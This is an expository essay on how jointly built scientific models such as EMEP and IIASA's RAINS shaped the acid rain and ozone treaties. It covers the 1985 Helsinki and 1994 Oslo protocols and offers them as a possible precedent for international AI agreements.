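# Jointly built scientific models in acid rain and ozone diplomacy as a precedent for AI agreements

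## Why negotiators use scientific models, and what it means to build one jointly

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, most of them from burning coal and oil, turn into acids in the air and fall to the ground, often several countries away. Governments in Europe and North America began negotiating over it in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s the European governments were bargaining over numbers from computer models they had all agreed to use. Over roughly the same years, governments agreed to study, and then to phase out, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters ultraviolet light from the sun. In the ozone negotiations, they relied on standing panels of experts.

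The acid rain and ozone negotiations bear on proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Harm from AI may also start in one country and affect another, and a few companies and governments hold much of the evidence about the risk. The acid rain negotiators had a shared model, meaning a model whose results the parties accept as a common basis for bargaining, whoever owns the code. It is hard to establish whether the model changed what they signed, because emissions fell for many reasons at once.

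### Unequal harm, unequal costs and suspect figures

Because of the wind, some countries receive much more acid rain pollution from a neighbour than they send back. EMEP, the jointly financed European programme that measures and models air pollution crossing borders, publishes a table of how much of each country's sulphur lands in each other country. The table is called a source-receptor matrix, though negotiators also called it a blame matrix. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke 2004), a history of the acid rain treaty by people who negotiated and ran it, reprints the table for 2000. About 74,000 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway that year, including 13,300 from British sources and 3,700 from Norwegian ones. The British contribution was slightly larger than Norway's total sulphur emissions, while the amount of Norwegian sulphur that fell on Britain rounds to zero.

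So Norway badly wanted other countries to cut emissions but had almost no cuts of its own to offer in exchange. Its soils, like those of most of its Nordic neighbours, are also poor at neutralising acid, which made each tonne of pollution from abroad more harmful. The cost of cutting emissions also differed between countries. The cheap options were mostly in southern and eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union was already replacing coal and fuel oil with natural gas for its own reasons.

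Negotiators also had to decide whose figures to believe. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash 2006) reports that scholars of international relations have long doubted that governments listen to science from abroad, since each suspects the others of producing information to gain an advantage. The early acid rain talks fit that description fairly well. In 1978 the British delegation openly doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden answered with their own data, which showed that several times more sulphur was landing on them than they emitted. The Soviet delegation pointed out that fallout from nuclear tests had crossed borders easily.

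EMEP, a programme that governments on both sides had set up together, produced its first results late that year, and they supported the Nordic case. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who took part in the talks and so was not a neutral witness, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's volume that this cornered the British. West Germany and France objected instead that the problem was not urgent for all of Europe. This was a modest but real gain, because the dispute had moved from whether the pollution travelled to who should care about it.

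### Two conventions and their protocols

The result was the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, or Air Convention, which 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed in November 1979 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The Nordic countries had wanted it to include emission cuts, but most Western governments refused, partly because they did not believe the East would carry them out. It became a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific obligations to separate treaties, called protocols, which each state may or may not join. Its central promise, quoted in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015), was that parties "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution, with no numerical targets or deadlines. The convention did incorporate EMEP, which gave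 the measuring and modelling a legal basis years before any limit existed. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) counts eight protocols since, the first of which, in 1984, was to fund EMEP.

Ozone diplomacy used the same structure. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliges its parties to cooperate in observation and research "in accordance with the means at their disposal", in the words of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, and to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited chlorofluorocarbons and related chemicals, and its parties have tightened those limits many times. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists a separate article on adopting protocols, whereas the drafters of the Air Convention deliberately left one out because several Western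 governments did not want to invite protocols. The more important difference is that ozone-destroying gases last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so nobody needed a blame matrix for them.

### Models and panels

An integrated assessment model links causes, effects and the costs of control in one calculation. An acid rain model starts with each country's emissions, calculates where the wind carries them, and compares the acid that lands with the amount the soils and lakes there can tolerate. It also estimates what each further cut would cost in each country. Negotiators can enter a proposal and see what it would achieve and who would pay. They can also enter an environmental target and find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it. RAINS, the best-known acid rain model, came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an institute near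 Vienna with backing from both East and West.

An assessment panel is a group of experts that reviews the evidence for governments but does not decide policy. It may draw on dozens of models or none, and it judges what is known and how firmly. It does not normally produce a number for each country. The ozone panels are of this kind. Clark and colleagues define an assessment broadly, as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it publicly available in a form useful for decisions. A report from an integrated model can also fit that definition, so the distinction between assessments and integrated models is not always sharp.

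Hordijk (1995), who led the RAINS work in its early years, complains in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* that the literature often fails to separate integrated assessment as a process from the model as a tool. The process includes the committees, the arguments over data and the repeated meetings between modellers and delegates. Clark and colleagues came to a similar view from their case studies of environmental assessments. In almost every case, they traced influence to the dealings among scientists, officials and interested groups rather than to the published report. If this is correct, a government that copied the software without the committees would leave out the more important part of the assessment.

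### Five questions about joint ownership

"Jointly built" can mean several things, depending on who supplies the data, writes the code, pays for the work, checks it, and chooses the scenarios to run. Under the Air Convention, the answer is different for nearly every one of these tasks.

Governments supply the data by reporting their own emissions and mapping how sensitive their own ecosystems are. Grennfelt and colleagues note that this work also built up expertise inside the countries. The Soviet Union was the main exception. EMEP's model needed emissions for each square of a map grid, which would have shown where Soviet industry was located. The Soviet government instead offered national totals and its own calculation of the pollution crossing its western border, for each 150-kilometre segment and at intervals of six hours or less. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and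 concluded that results from the Soviet and Norwegian models were comparable, and the arrangement went into the convention. Western governments accepted results from a model they did not run, based on inputs they could not see, because they had some way to compare those results with their own.

Separate institutions, rather than a joint team, wrote the code. Meteorological centres in Oslo and Moscow wrote the models of how pollution travels, and IIASA wrote RAINS. The Moscow centre lacked computing power, and American export restrictions made it hard to get a Western computer. Sending one there took what Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors describe as serious multilateral diplomacy.

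The Nordic countries and the Soviet Union, the most interested parties, funded the EMEP centres at first, with help from the UN Environment Programme and donations. The 1984 protocol replaced this with compulsory shares based on the UN budget scale. By 2004 the centres cost about $2.1 million a year, a small sum for a treaty system covering two continents. Germany owed about 23% of it and Norway, which hosted two of the centres, owed 1.5%, while Canada and the United States contributed voluntarily. The programmes that monitor damage to forests and lakes never got equally secure funding, and Grennfelt and colleagues blame this for gaps in the programmes' data and in the comparison of their methods.

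To check the measurements, experts from EMEP's chemical centre in Norway visited monitoring stations, though some Eastern-bloc governments were slow to let them in. Laboratories also compared their results in joint trials. For RAINS, countries and industry groups could recheck IIASA's data before settling their negotiating positions. It is less clear how many could do so in depth, because the modellers admit in *Clearing the Air* that, as RAINS grew more complex, only a limited number of closely involved experts understood it in detail.

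The negotiators chose the scenarios. Their working group asked for particular calculations, the modellers brought results to the next meeting, and the delegates refined their requests. Governments may have valued this most of the five kinds of control, because whoever picks the scenarios decides which possible agreements have their costs estimated.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

In research on environmental assessments, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that information influences decisions only if its users find it sufficiently credible, relevant and legitimate. Information is credible if users think it is scientifically sound. It is relevant, which they call salient, if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if users see the process behind it as fair and attentive to their concerns.

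All three depend on who is judging, so the same study can be credible in Oslo and suspect in London. Few ministers can check an atmospheric model, so they judge it by who took part and which institution ran it. Doing well on two of the three does not make up for failing on the other. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which its intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, largely ignored because it did not address their questions. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

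Raising one quality can lower another. When delegates choose the scenarios, the results become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the science. If scientists work apart from the delegates to protect their credibility, they may answer questions the delegates don't have. These claims rest on case studies, and Clark and colleagues say they were developing propositions rather than testing them. The three qualities work better as a checklist than as a law, because even an assessment that has all of them may change nothing.

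### The 1985 Helsinki protocol

Negotiators set the first limits on acid rain without an integrated model. At the first meeting of the Air Convention's governing body, in June 1983, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The United States and Britain objected that the figure had no scientific justification. Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the convention's working group on strategies, concedes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's volume that the objection was correct.

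Governments moved faster than scientists. From 1982, alarm over dying forests turned West Germany from an opponent of emission cuts into an advocate. Ten countries committed to the 30% cut in Ottawa in March 1984, and much of the Eastern bloc joined at a larger conference in Munich that June. Dieter Jost, a German delegate, recalls the calculation that persuaded officials in Munich over an afternoon and evening. Equipment for cleaning flue gas removes 80 to 95% of a power station's sulphur dioxide, so fitting it to all power stations, new and old, would cut most countries' emissions by about 30%. The calculation was based on what was technically possible, not on how much pollution lakes or forests could tolerate.

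Governments signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985 (*Clearing the Air* gives the number of signatories as both 19 and 21). It let a state cut either its emissions or the amount crossing its borders, an option that suited Soviet secrecy. According to Byrne, Poland, Spain, Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia did not join. Björkbom suspects that Moscow supported the protocol less to protect lakes than to divide NATO during the quarrel over new American missiles in Europe. He considers this the most likely explanation but has no document to prove it.

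InforMEA, a United Nations information portal on environmental treaties, reports that the protocol's 21 parties together cut sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993, that all of them met the target, and that eleven achieved cuts of at least 60%. It attributes these cuts to the protocol, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Soviet Union had already planned a 43% cut in its European territory when it agreed to 30%. Other countries were switching to nuclear power and gas because of decisions made before the convention, and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989. Some countries that never joined the protocol made cuts about as large as its members did.

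A flat percentage cut is easy for delegates to understand, and anyone with two years of emission figures can verify it. But a country whose sulphur blows out to sea must cut by the same percentage as one whose sulphur lands on sensitive lakes, whatever the cut costs each of them. A flat cut also penalises countries that acted before the base year, a point the Dutch had often raised about their own earlier reductions.

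*Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* cites both Helsinki, the first step on acid rain, and the Vienna Convention as agreements that governments reached without a model, so a first treaty evidently does not need one. Delegates at Helsinki did have some shared science. EMEP had been tracing sulphur across borders since the late 1970s, and they knew from it that emissions had to fall, but not by how much or where. They had no model linking the sulphur to ecological damage and cost. Comparing Helsinki with the later protocols can therefore show what that link added, but not how much the earlier measurements had already contributed.

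Every party complied with the Helsinki Protocol, so the comparison has to focus on what governments signed. Did the shared science change the size of the cuts, how governments divided them, or who was willing to join? And would the same hold for AI? The acid rain scientists had the advantage of data already collected for another purpose. Grennfelt and colleagues recount that when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén raised the alarm in 1967, he could draw on rain chemistry records from a network that another Swede had set up twenty years earlier to find out how much the rain was fertilising crops.

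## How the RAINS acid rain model worked and who built it

RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation, supplied the link between sulphur, damage and cost that the delegates at Helsinki had lacked. A team at IIASA began building it in 1983 as a chain of fairly simple models, each feeding its results into the next. *Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, 1987) describes an early version that ran on a personal computer and covered 27 countries from 1960 to 2040. That version dealt mainly with sulphur. Later versions added nitrogen and ozone, and RAINS's successor, GAINS, added greenhouse gases.

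### From fuel to emissions and costs

To calculate sulphur emissions, the team first tabulated how much energy each country's power stations, refineries, industry, households and transport had obtained from each fuel and might obtain in future. Dividing that energy by the fuel's heat value gives the fuel's weight, and multiplying the weight by the sulphur content gives the amount of sulphur in the fuel. Some of the sulphur stays in the ash, and control equipment may remove more. The rest enters the air, along with sulphur from industrial processes that do not burn fuel. The team adjusted the model's parameters to match each country's emissions in 1980, the year with the most complete and comparable figures.

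Projected emissions depend heavily on the energy forecast, and the team offered users three: the governments' official projections, one with as much natural gas as possible, and one in which Western Europe built no nuclear plants after 1990. The compilers of the official Western projections warned that these might reflect policy goals rather than the most likely outcome. Users could also enter their own forecasts. *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies* (Schopp, Amann and colleagues, 1999) describes a later version in which the forecasts for countries outside the European Union came from their governments' submissions to the UN Economic Commission for Europe. A government's own forecast therefore affected the size of the cut the model calculated for its country.

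A country can emit less sulphur by saving energy, switching fuels, buying low-sulphur versions of the same fuel, or removing the sulphur during or after combustion. RAINS estimated the cost of all of these except energy saving. In 1987 the team explained that it left out energy saving because countries save energy for many purposes besides cleaner air. Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), in *Science and Strategies in Europe*, gave a different reason, that most countries lacked adequate data. Leaving it out could make emission cuts look more expensive than they needed to be.

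The model spreads the purchase price of control equipment over the plant's lifetime, adds running costs such as labour, electricity and waste disposal, and divides the total by the sulphur removed. It uses the same technical data for each type of equipment in every country, but country-specific figures for the fuel's sulphur content, boiler size, operating hours and local prices. Much of the cost information came from West German power stations. The modellers wanted a common basis for comparing countries and did not promise exact costs. A common basis is easier to produce and probably more useful in a negotiation.

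A country's cost curve ranks its options for cutting emissions from the cheapest per tonne to the most expensive. It shows the minimum the country would have to spend to reach any given level of emissions. The curve normally starts low, with measures such as cleaner oil, and gets steeper as only the expensive equipment remains.

### From emissions to deposition

The next step uses the source-receptor matrix. For any square of the map, each 150 kilometres across, RAINS calculates deposition as

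Dⱼ = a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + aₙⱼEₙ + bⱼ

Here E₁ to Eₙ are the emissions of the n countries, and j is the square receiving the pollution, called the receptor. Each a is a transfer coefficient, the deposition in that square per unit of one country's emissions. The last term, b, is background deposition that the model does not trace to any country.

The equation assumes that if a country halves its emissions, its contribution falls by half everywhere. Air chemistry isn't strictly proportional, but experiments with the EMEP model showed that the assumption was reasonable for sulphur over a full year and for a country's emissions as a whole. Fixed coefficients also assume that the pollution keeps coming from the same parts of each country. When the IIASA team varied the emissions of each map square by 50% in either direction while holding the national total constant, deposition changed by only about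 10 to 15%.

The matrix is more reliable for the total sulphur falling on a place than for any one country's share of it, although governments quarrelled over the shares. Alcamo and colleagues found that year-to-year differences in weather shifted the amount of East German sulphur falling on Illmitz in Austria by about 32% either way. For sulphur from all countries together, the typical figure was 13%, because a wind that brings more from one neighbour often brings less from another.

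The coefficients originated in a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial countries. When the Swedish delegate Göran Persson raised acid rain in its air pollution committee in the late 1960s, most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to Grennfelt and colleagues, he changed their minds with the argument about nuclear fallout that the Soviet delegation would use again in 1978. Eleven countries joined the study. According to Grennfelt (2018), in *Acid Rain*, it ran from 1972 to 1975, with Nordic scientists planning the methods and the Norwegian Institute for Air Research coordinating the work. The participants compiled emission inventories, measured pollution in the air and in rain, and calculated the first blame matrices. Their 1977 report concluded that emissions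 from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country.

The countries with the most to gain from that conclusion had led the study, which covered only the West. EMEP, which began in 1977, extended the work to both sides of the Iron Curtain. Hov and Grennfelt explain in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* that Moscow got one of the two modelling centres to balance East and West. Staff from both centres and from the chemical centre in Norway met every year in Oslo or Moscow to exchange results. The 1984 financing protocol gave the centres a dependable income. The eastern centre stayed in Moscow until the Western economic boycott of Russia after 2022, when it moved to Ljubljana.

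RAINS took its sulphur matrix from the Oslo centre, so the most contentious numbers in the model came from one institute, in a country that badly wanted others to cut their emissions. From the mid-1980s, German, British and Dutch groups developed their own models, which both challenged and complemented Oslo's. Eurotrac, a large German-led research programme, started in 1988, partly because academic scientists believed EMEP's science was out of date. Hov and Grennfelt recall that policymakers took limited notice of it because they were content with existing arrangements. Hov has worked at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, which runs the Oslo centre, so he is not a neutral judge of the rivalry. Still, the episode suggests that once governments had agreed on a model, better science elsewhere was not enough to replace it. Many of Eurotrac's scientists also worked with EMEP, and their improvements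 reached the official model that way.

### From deposition to critical loads

Deciding how much acid deposition is too much requires knowing what it does to lakes and forests, so the 1987 version of RAINS tried to simulate the damage directly. For forest soils, it compared the acid arriving each year with the rate at which weathering minerals could neutralise it, and tracked the soil's remaining capacity to neutralise acid. The results were discouraging for supporters of a flat cut. If every European country reduced its emissions by 30%, 27% of West German forest soils would be in the most acid class in 2000 and 53% in 2040. With strong controls everywhere, the figures were 5% and 6%.

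These simulations needed much data that nobody had for all of Europe. Trees catch more dry sulphur than open ground does, so the team assumed forests received twice as much, although published estimates ran from 1.1 to 3.9 times. It also assumed that alkaline dust neutralised a third of the acid everywhere. The thickness of the soil around lakes alone explained over 35% of the variation in their calculated acidity, and the team had only some of the field measurements it wanted.

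The critical load was a simpler test. It is the highest annual deposition that an ecosystem can take without long-term damage, as far as is known. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid readily and have high critical loads, while thin soils on granite have low ones. To calculate a critical load, scientists pick a chemical limit that stands in for biological harm. For forests, they usually limit the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, since acid releases aluminium that is toxic to roots. For lakes, they use the water's remaining capacity to neutralise acid, which indicates the danger to fish. They then work backwards to the highest deposition that would keep the soil or water within the limit.

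One map square can contain up to 100,000 separate critical loads, one for each patch of forest or water. RAINS sorts them by sensitivity, weights them by area, and compares them with the single deposition figure for the square to calculate the percentage of the ecosystem area that receives more than its critical load. This percentage measures risk and doesn't predict how many trees or fish will die. It also doesn't account for the decades a soil may take to acidify after deposition exceeds the critical load, or to recover after deposition falls below it.

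Governments contributed more to the critical loads than to any other part of the model. The idea of critical loads dates from 1982, and the Swedish official Jan Nilsson promoted it in a series of Nordic workshops for scientists and policymakers. Many scientists were sceptical at first, but industry and negotiators wanted a firmer basis for emission controls than another round percentage cut. In 1988, the Air Convention's governing body decided that the next negotiations on sulphur and nitrogen should start from critical loads and asked every party to map its own. The Netherlands took the lead in preparing the mapping manuals, and a coordination centre at the Dutch public health institute compiled the national maps into a European database.

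Each government thus influenced how sensitive its own territory appeared, and so how much its neighbours would have to cut emissions. This gave downwind countries a motive to exaggerate their sensitivity. The common manuals and the need to defend the figures before experts from other countries limited how much they could do so.

### Scenario mode and optimisation mode

In scenario mode, the user picks an energy forecast and a set of controls, works forwards through the chain, and changes the controls if the result is too expensive or protects too little. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, say that after a few hours of training, officials could use RAINS to answer such questions within minutes.

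Optimisation mode works backwards from an environmental target. The computer searches for the set of national emissions that would

minimise C₁(E₁) + C₂(E₂) + … + Cₙ(Eₙ)

subject to a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + aₙⱼEₙ + bⱼ ≤ Tⱼ at every receptor j.

C₁(E₁) is the cost to country 1 of cutting its emissions to E₁, taken from its cost curve. Tⱼ is the highest deposition allowed at receptor j. Further limits keep each country's cut within what the available technology could deliver. Because everything in the sulphur version is linear or made of straight segments, the standard method of linear programming finds the cheapest solution. Users could also set a budget and look for the largest emissions cut it would buy.

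The 1987 paper shows what optimisation changed. One plan applied the same strong controls in every country. Another met a deposition limit of 5 grams of sulphur per square metre a year almost everywhere in Europe at the lowest total cost. Both reduced European emissions by 58%, and the calculated effects on forest soils were similar, but the second was significantly cheaper. It also distributed the work very differently. France's emissions fell from 1,657,000 tonnes of sulphur in 1980 to 180,000, where uniform controls would have left 448,000. Spain and Denmark made no cuts at all. (The text of the paper adds a condition that every country cut at least 30%, which its own table of results contradicts.)

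Targets could take several forms. A single deposition limit for all of Europe must be loose enough for the most polluted regions to reach, so places that already meet it don't have to improve. Gap closure avoids this by requiring the same relative improvement everywhere. If a lake receives 20 units more than its critical load, a 60% gap closure reduces the excess to 8 units.

Schopp and colleagues explain that most map squares would end up well below their targets, but the few that only just met them could largely determine who had to cut emissions and by how much. Critics objected that Europe might spend heavily to satisfy one doubtful number in one square. In their work on ozone, the modellers therefore let a square miss its target if other squares in the same country beat theirs by enough to compensate.

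### A worked example with two countries

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 kilotonnes (kt) of sulphur, and both affect the same lake. Each kilotonne from A adds 0.10 units of deposition and each kilotonne from B adds 0.30, because B is closer and upwind. Background deposition is 5 units, so the lake receives 10 + 30 + 5 = 45. Its critical load is 25, so the excess is 20. A 60% gap closure removes 12 of those 20 units, so the deposition target is 33.

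Cutting a kilotonne costs 1 million in A and 2 million in B, but a cut in B reduces deposition in the lake three times as much. Removing one unit of deposition therefore costs 10 million in A and about 6.7 million in B, so the cheapest plan is for B to cut 40 kt and A to cut nothing, which lowers deposition by 12 units. If both countries instead cut by 30%, or 30 kt each, deposition falls by the same amount (0.10 × 30 + 0.30 × 30 = 12).

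| Plan | A cuts | B cuts | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0 | 40 kt | 0 | 80 million | 80 million |
| Equal 30% cuts | 30 kt | 30 kt | 30 million | 60 million | 90 million |

The cheaper plan saves 10 million overall, but B pays the whole cost, which is 20 million more than it would pay under equal cuts. A could give B 25 million and both would still be better off than with equal cuts. The optimisation doesn't include such a payment, because it minimises the total cost and has no rule for who should pay it. So B's delegates have good reason to prefer the flat percentage, even though they can see that it wastes money.

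They also have a reason to check the data. If B's transfer coefficient were below 0.20 instead of 0.30, or its costs above 3 million per kilotonne, the cheapest plan would start with cuts in A. An error of one third in the coefficient would be enough, and the weather shifted East Germany's contribution at Illmitz by about that much from one year to the next. The real model is less prone to sudden reversals than this example, because each further cut costs a country more and the cheapest plan usually spreads the cuts over many countries.

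### Who owned RAINS

IIASA wrote RAINS, and no committee of governments designed it, so in that sense the parties did not build it jointly. Some of its components came from other institutions. For example, until EMEP's nitrogen model was ready, RAINS used coefficients from a British laboratory for nitrogen oxides and from the University of Utrecht for ammonia.

The data were produced more collectively, except for the costs, which IIASA calculated from technical and price data. IIASA staff reviewed the inputs with each country in bilateral sessions, where a government like B's could correct a wrong price or boiler size before it affected a proposed national limit. But each government mainly checked its own numbers and had to trust that its neighbours' sessions were equally strict.

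Hordijk and Amann, who both led the work at IIASA, attribute much of the trust in RAINS to the institute's multinational staff and its backing from both East and West, because nobody could dismiss the results as Swedish or Russian. This is plausible, but they are vouching for their own neutrality. The acid rain project's funding was less balanced than the institute's general funding. The 1991 summary by Alcamo and colleagues acknowledges support from government bodies in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, and Sweden and Norway had been pressing for emission cuts since the 1970s.

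The project also had support in countries with more to lose from emission cuts. Poland emitted about seven times as much sulphur as Sweden in 1980, and its meteorological institute was a major collaborator. In a joint foreword signed in July 1989, the environment ministers of Poland and the Netherlands called RAINS a credible tool for policy. Hungarian scientists used it as the starting point for a national model, and East Germany's model incorporated parts of it. A task force under the Air Convention recommended that the parties use RAINS, which gave the model a standing that funding alone could not have provided.

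Negotiators chose the scenarios, but the modellers kept a good deal of influence over the calculation. They selected which map squares the optimisation would consider, since including all of them took too much computing power, and they judged how far each part of the model could be trusted. These technical choices could affect what a country had to pay, as the binding squares showed.

### The 2001 uncertainty analysis

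By the late 1990s, IIASA was using RAINS to support talks on a protocol covering several pollutants and on a parallel EU directive, and industry and governments wanted to know how far they could rely on it. Earlier studies had tested single parts of the model. Five IIASA researchers then analysed the whole chain from fuel use to ecosystems, with part of the funding from the British environment ministry. In *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, Suutari, Amann and colleagues (2001) assigned an error to each main input, largely by expert judgement, and calculated how the errors combined for 1990 and for a projection of 2010. For western European fuel use, they assumed a standard deviation of 6% in 1990 and 12% in 2010.

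Estimates of national emissions were more certain than many of the figures used to calculate them, because independent errors partly cancel when many sources are added up. For sulphur dioxide in 1990, the 95% confidence interval was ±6% for France, ±23% for the former Yugoslavia, and between ±10% and ±15% for most countries. Experts generally considered nitrogen oxide figures much less reliable than sulphur figures, and the analysis assumed larger errors for them, yet Britain's national totals for the two pollutants were about equally certain. Most British sulphur came from coal power stations, so a single error there had a large effect on the total, while nitrogen oxides came more evenly from cars, lorries, power stations and factories.

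The errors cancel out to the extent that they are independent. If a government had understated the sulphur content of all its coal, the mistakes would add up instead. The researchers found it hard to tell even whether some errors would go in the same direction or in opposite ones, and they could include very few of these correlations.

Estimates of the percentage of ecosystems protected were much less certain than estimates of emissions. The central estimate was that 2.7% of Europe's ecosystem area would still receive too much acid in 2010, with a 5% chance that the figure would be below 0.9% and a 5% chance that it would be above 7.2%. The range was wider in some countries. In the Czech Republic, it ran from 2.2% to 55.3%, with a central estimate of 13.9%. Errors cancel poorly at this stage because an ecosystem counts as either protected or unprotected. Where deposition is close to the critical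 load, a small change in deposition or in the critical load can move a large area from one group to the other.

Negotiators had been using the central estimates. Suutari and colleagues pointed out that this meant accepting a 50% chance of missing the environmental targets, and that governments should decide how certain they wanted to be of meeting them as well as how much they wanted to protect. Greater certainty would have required deeper, more expensive cuts, and the model could not determine how much that certainty was worth.

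These ranges are rough, and the researchers called their error estimates the most uncertain element of the analysis. They had applied figures for critical loads in German forests to the whole continent, and their treatment of how pollution travels through the air covered mainly variation in weather. They were also examining their own institute's model, but still reported that in the worst case Europe would "massively fail" to reach its targets.

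A more serious gap for negotiators was that the method could trace errors only through sums and products, not through steps that rank or swap options, such as the search for the cheapest plan. The analysis therefore showed how well a given set of national limits would protect ecosystems, but not whether better data would have produced different limits. A 1994 study by Sorensen, which Suutari and colleagues review, had come closer to answering that question by varying the cost assumptions. The overall pattern of cuts across Europe hardly changed, but the results for individual countries sometimes did.

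## The 1994 Oslo sulphur protocol: from model scenario to national ceilings

Governments used RAINS to prepare the next sulphur treaty, which they signed in Oslo on 14 June 1994. The Helsinki Protocol set a target only for 1993, and the Air Convention's governing body had decided in 1988 that new limits should be based on critical loads. Governments then took six years to agree on how close deposition had to come to those loads, and by when.

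### A 60% emission cut and a 60% gap closure

Hordijk and Amann recall that negotiators were initially set on a uniform 60% cut in every country's emissions, double the Helsinki figure. The scenario behind the final treaty also used 60%, but for gap closure, the cut in the excess over the critical load. The cheapest plan for achieving this then determined each country's emission cut.

The lake in the earlier two-country example shows how much the two targets can differ. It receives 45 units of acid, 5 of them background, and its critical load is 25. A 30% cut in both countries' emissions closed 60% of the gap. A 60% cut in both would lower deposition to 21, which is more protection than the lake needs. If the lake lay on granite and its critical load were 2, the excess would be 43 units, and closing 60% of it would take an emission cut of about 65%. Gap closure can therefore require a larger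 cut than the flat 60% target where ecosystems are very sensitive, and a much smaller one where they are not.

Hordijk and Amann estimate that the switch saved several billion euros a year compared with the flat cut. The comparison assumes that governments would have signed and carried out a flat 60% cut, which is doubtful, since Britain, Poland and Spain had all stayed out of the 30% one. Hordijk and Amann concede that a flat cut looks fair. Unequal cuts can distort competition between industries in different countries, and delegates accepted them only slowly, after many sample calculations.

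### The scenarios of 1992 and 1993

In June 1992, a task force under the Air Convention met in Bilthoven in the Netherlands to discuss eleven scenarios it had requested from IIASA. *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1992) began with what governments already planned to do. Those plans would lower European emissions by 39% between 1980 and 2000, at a cost of 15.4 billion German marks a year, and leave 22% of ecosystems above their critical loads. That share varied widely between countries, at 95% in the Netherlands, 82% in Poland and 72% in Norway, but only 2% in Greece and Portugal.

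Most of the other scenarios differed in how much damage they accepted. One closed 30% of the gap. Three allowed deposition of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times the critical load, and another aimed to protect half the ecosystems in each map square instead of 95%. One scenario did not use the map of critical loads and instead set a common minimum that each country should be willing to pay per tonne removed. Another used deposition targets that governments had chosen for their own territory. The IIASA team noted that these targets reflected politics and economics as well as ecology.

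By August 1993, negotiators were working from a newer scenario called A5, which Klaassen (1993) describes in *Sulfur Emission Trading and Regulation in Europe*, written at IIASA during the talks. For each map square, the modellers took the deposition level at which 95% of the ecosystems would be safe and required countries to close 60% of the gap between that level and 1990 deposition. Parts of Spain, Portugal and Russia were already below the safe level, so the safe level became the limit there.

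RAINS then calculated the cheapest set of national cuts under two conditions: no country would do less than it already planned, and ships would keep burning the same fuel, although cleaner fuel would have been cost-effective. A5 was therefore the cheapest only of the plans the negotiators were prepared to consider.

Delegates could also consult two rival models, ASAM from Imperial College London and CASM from the Stockholm Environment Institute. These served mainly as checks on RAINS and supported its central message that flat cuts are an expensive way to protect ecosystems, but they were not fully independent. The UNECE (1999), the UN commission that hosts the Air Convention, notes that Imperial College had updated ASAM with IIASA's latest cost curves. When two models share cost data, their agreement gives some reassurance about the method of calculation but none about the costs.

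Hordijk and Amann write that A5, the chosen scenario, would leave 7% of ecosystems above their critical loads, against 30% in 1990, and that it became the basis of the protocol "with minor alterations". Klaassen's account from November 1993 suggests the alterations were larger. After negotiators asked governments what they were willing to do, a provisional schedule emerged in which several countries, most of them eastern, could wait until 2010 to make the A5 cuts, and some would never make them.

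### What governments signed

The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) gives each country an emission ceiling for 2000, and about half of them further ceilings for 2005 or 2010. It lists 1980 and 1990 emissions beside the ceilings but leaves out the cuts that RAINS had assigned, so readers can't tell from the treaty which governments fell short of those cuts or by how much. The 1990 emissions are still a useful baseline because they show how much of its promised cut each country had already made before serious talks on the ceilings began.

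| Country | Emissions in 1980 (thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide) | Cut already made by 1990 | Cut signed for 2000 | For 2005 | For 2010 | Final ceiling compared with 1990 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 23% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 74% lower |
| Germany | 7,494 | 23% | 83% | 87% | none | 83% lower |
| Poland | 4,100 | 22% | 37% | 47% | 66% | 56% lower |
| Spain | 3,319 | 30% | 35% | none | none | 7% lower |
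| Norway | 142 | 62% | 76% | none | none | 37% lower |
| Russia (European part) | 7,161 | 38% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 4% lower |

*The signed cuts are relative to 1980 and come directly from the protocol. The cuts already made by 1990 and the figures in the last column are calculations from its emissions and ceilings.*

Russia's ceiling for 2000 was only 20,000 tonnes below its 1990 emissions, a cut of less than half a per cent. Poland accepted a substantial cut but got until 2010 to make most of it. The reason given in the preamble for this leniency is that sulphur controls would be a relatively heavy burden on economies in transition from communism. Britain was much richer but got a similar delay. It agreed to cut emissions by 50% by 2000, compared with Germany's 83%, and by 80% by 2010.

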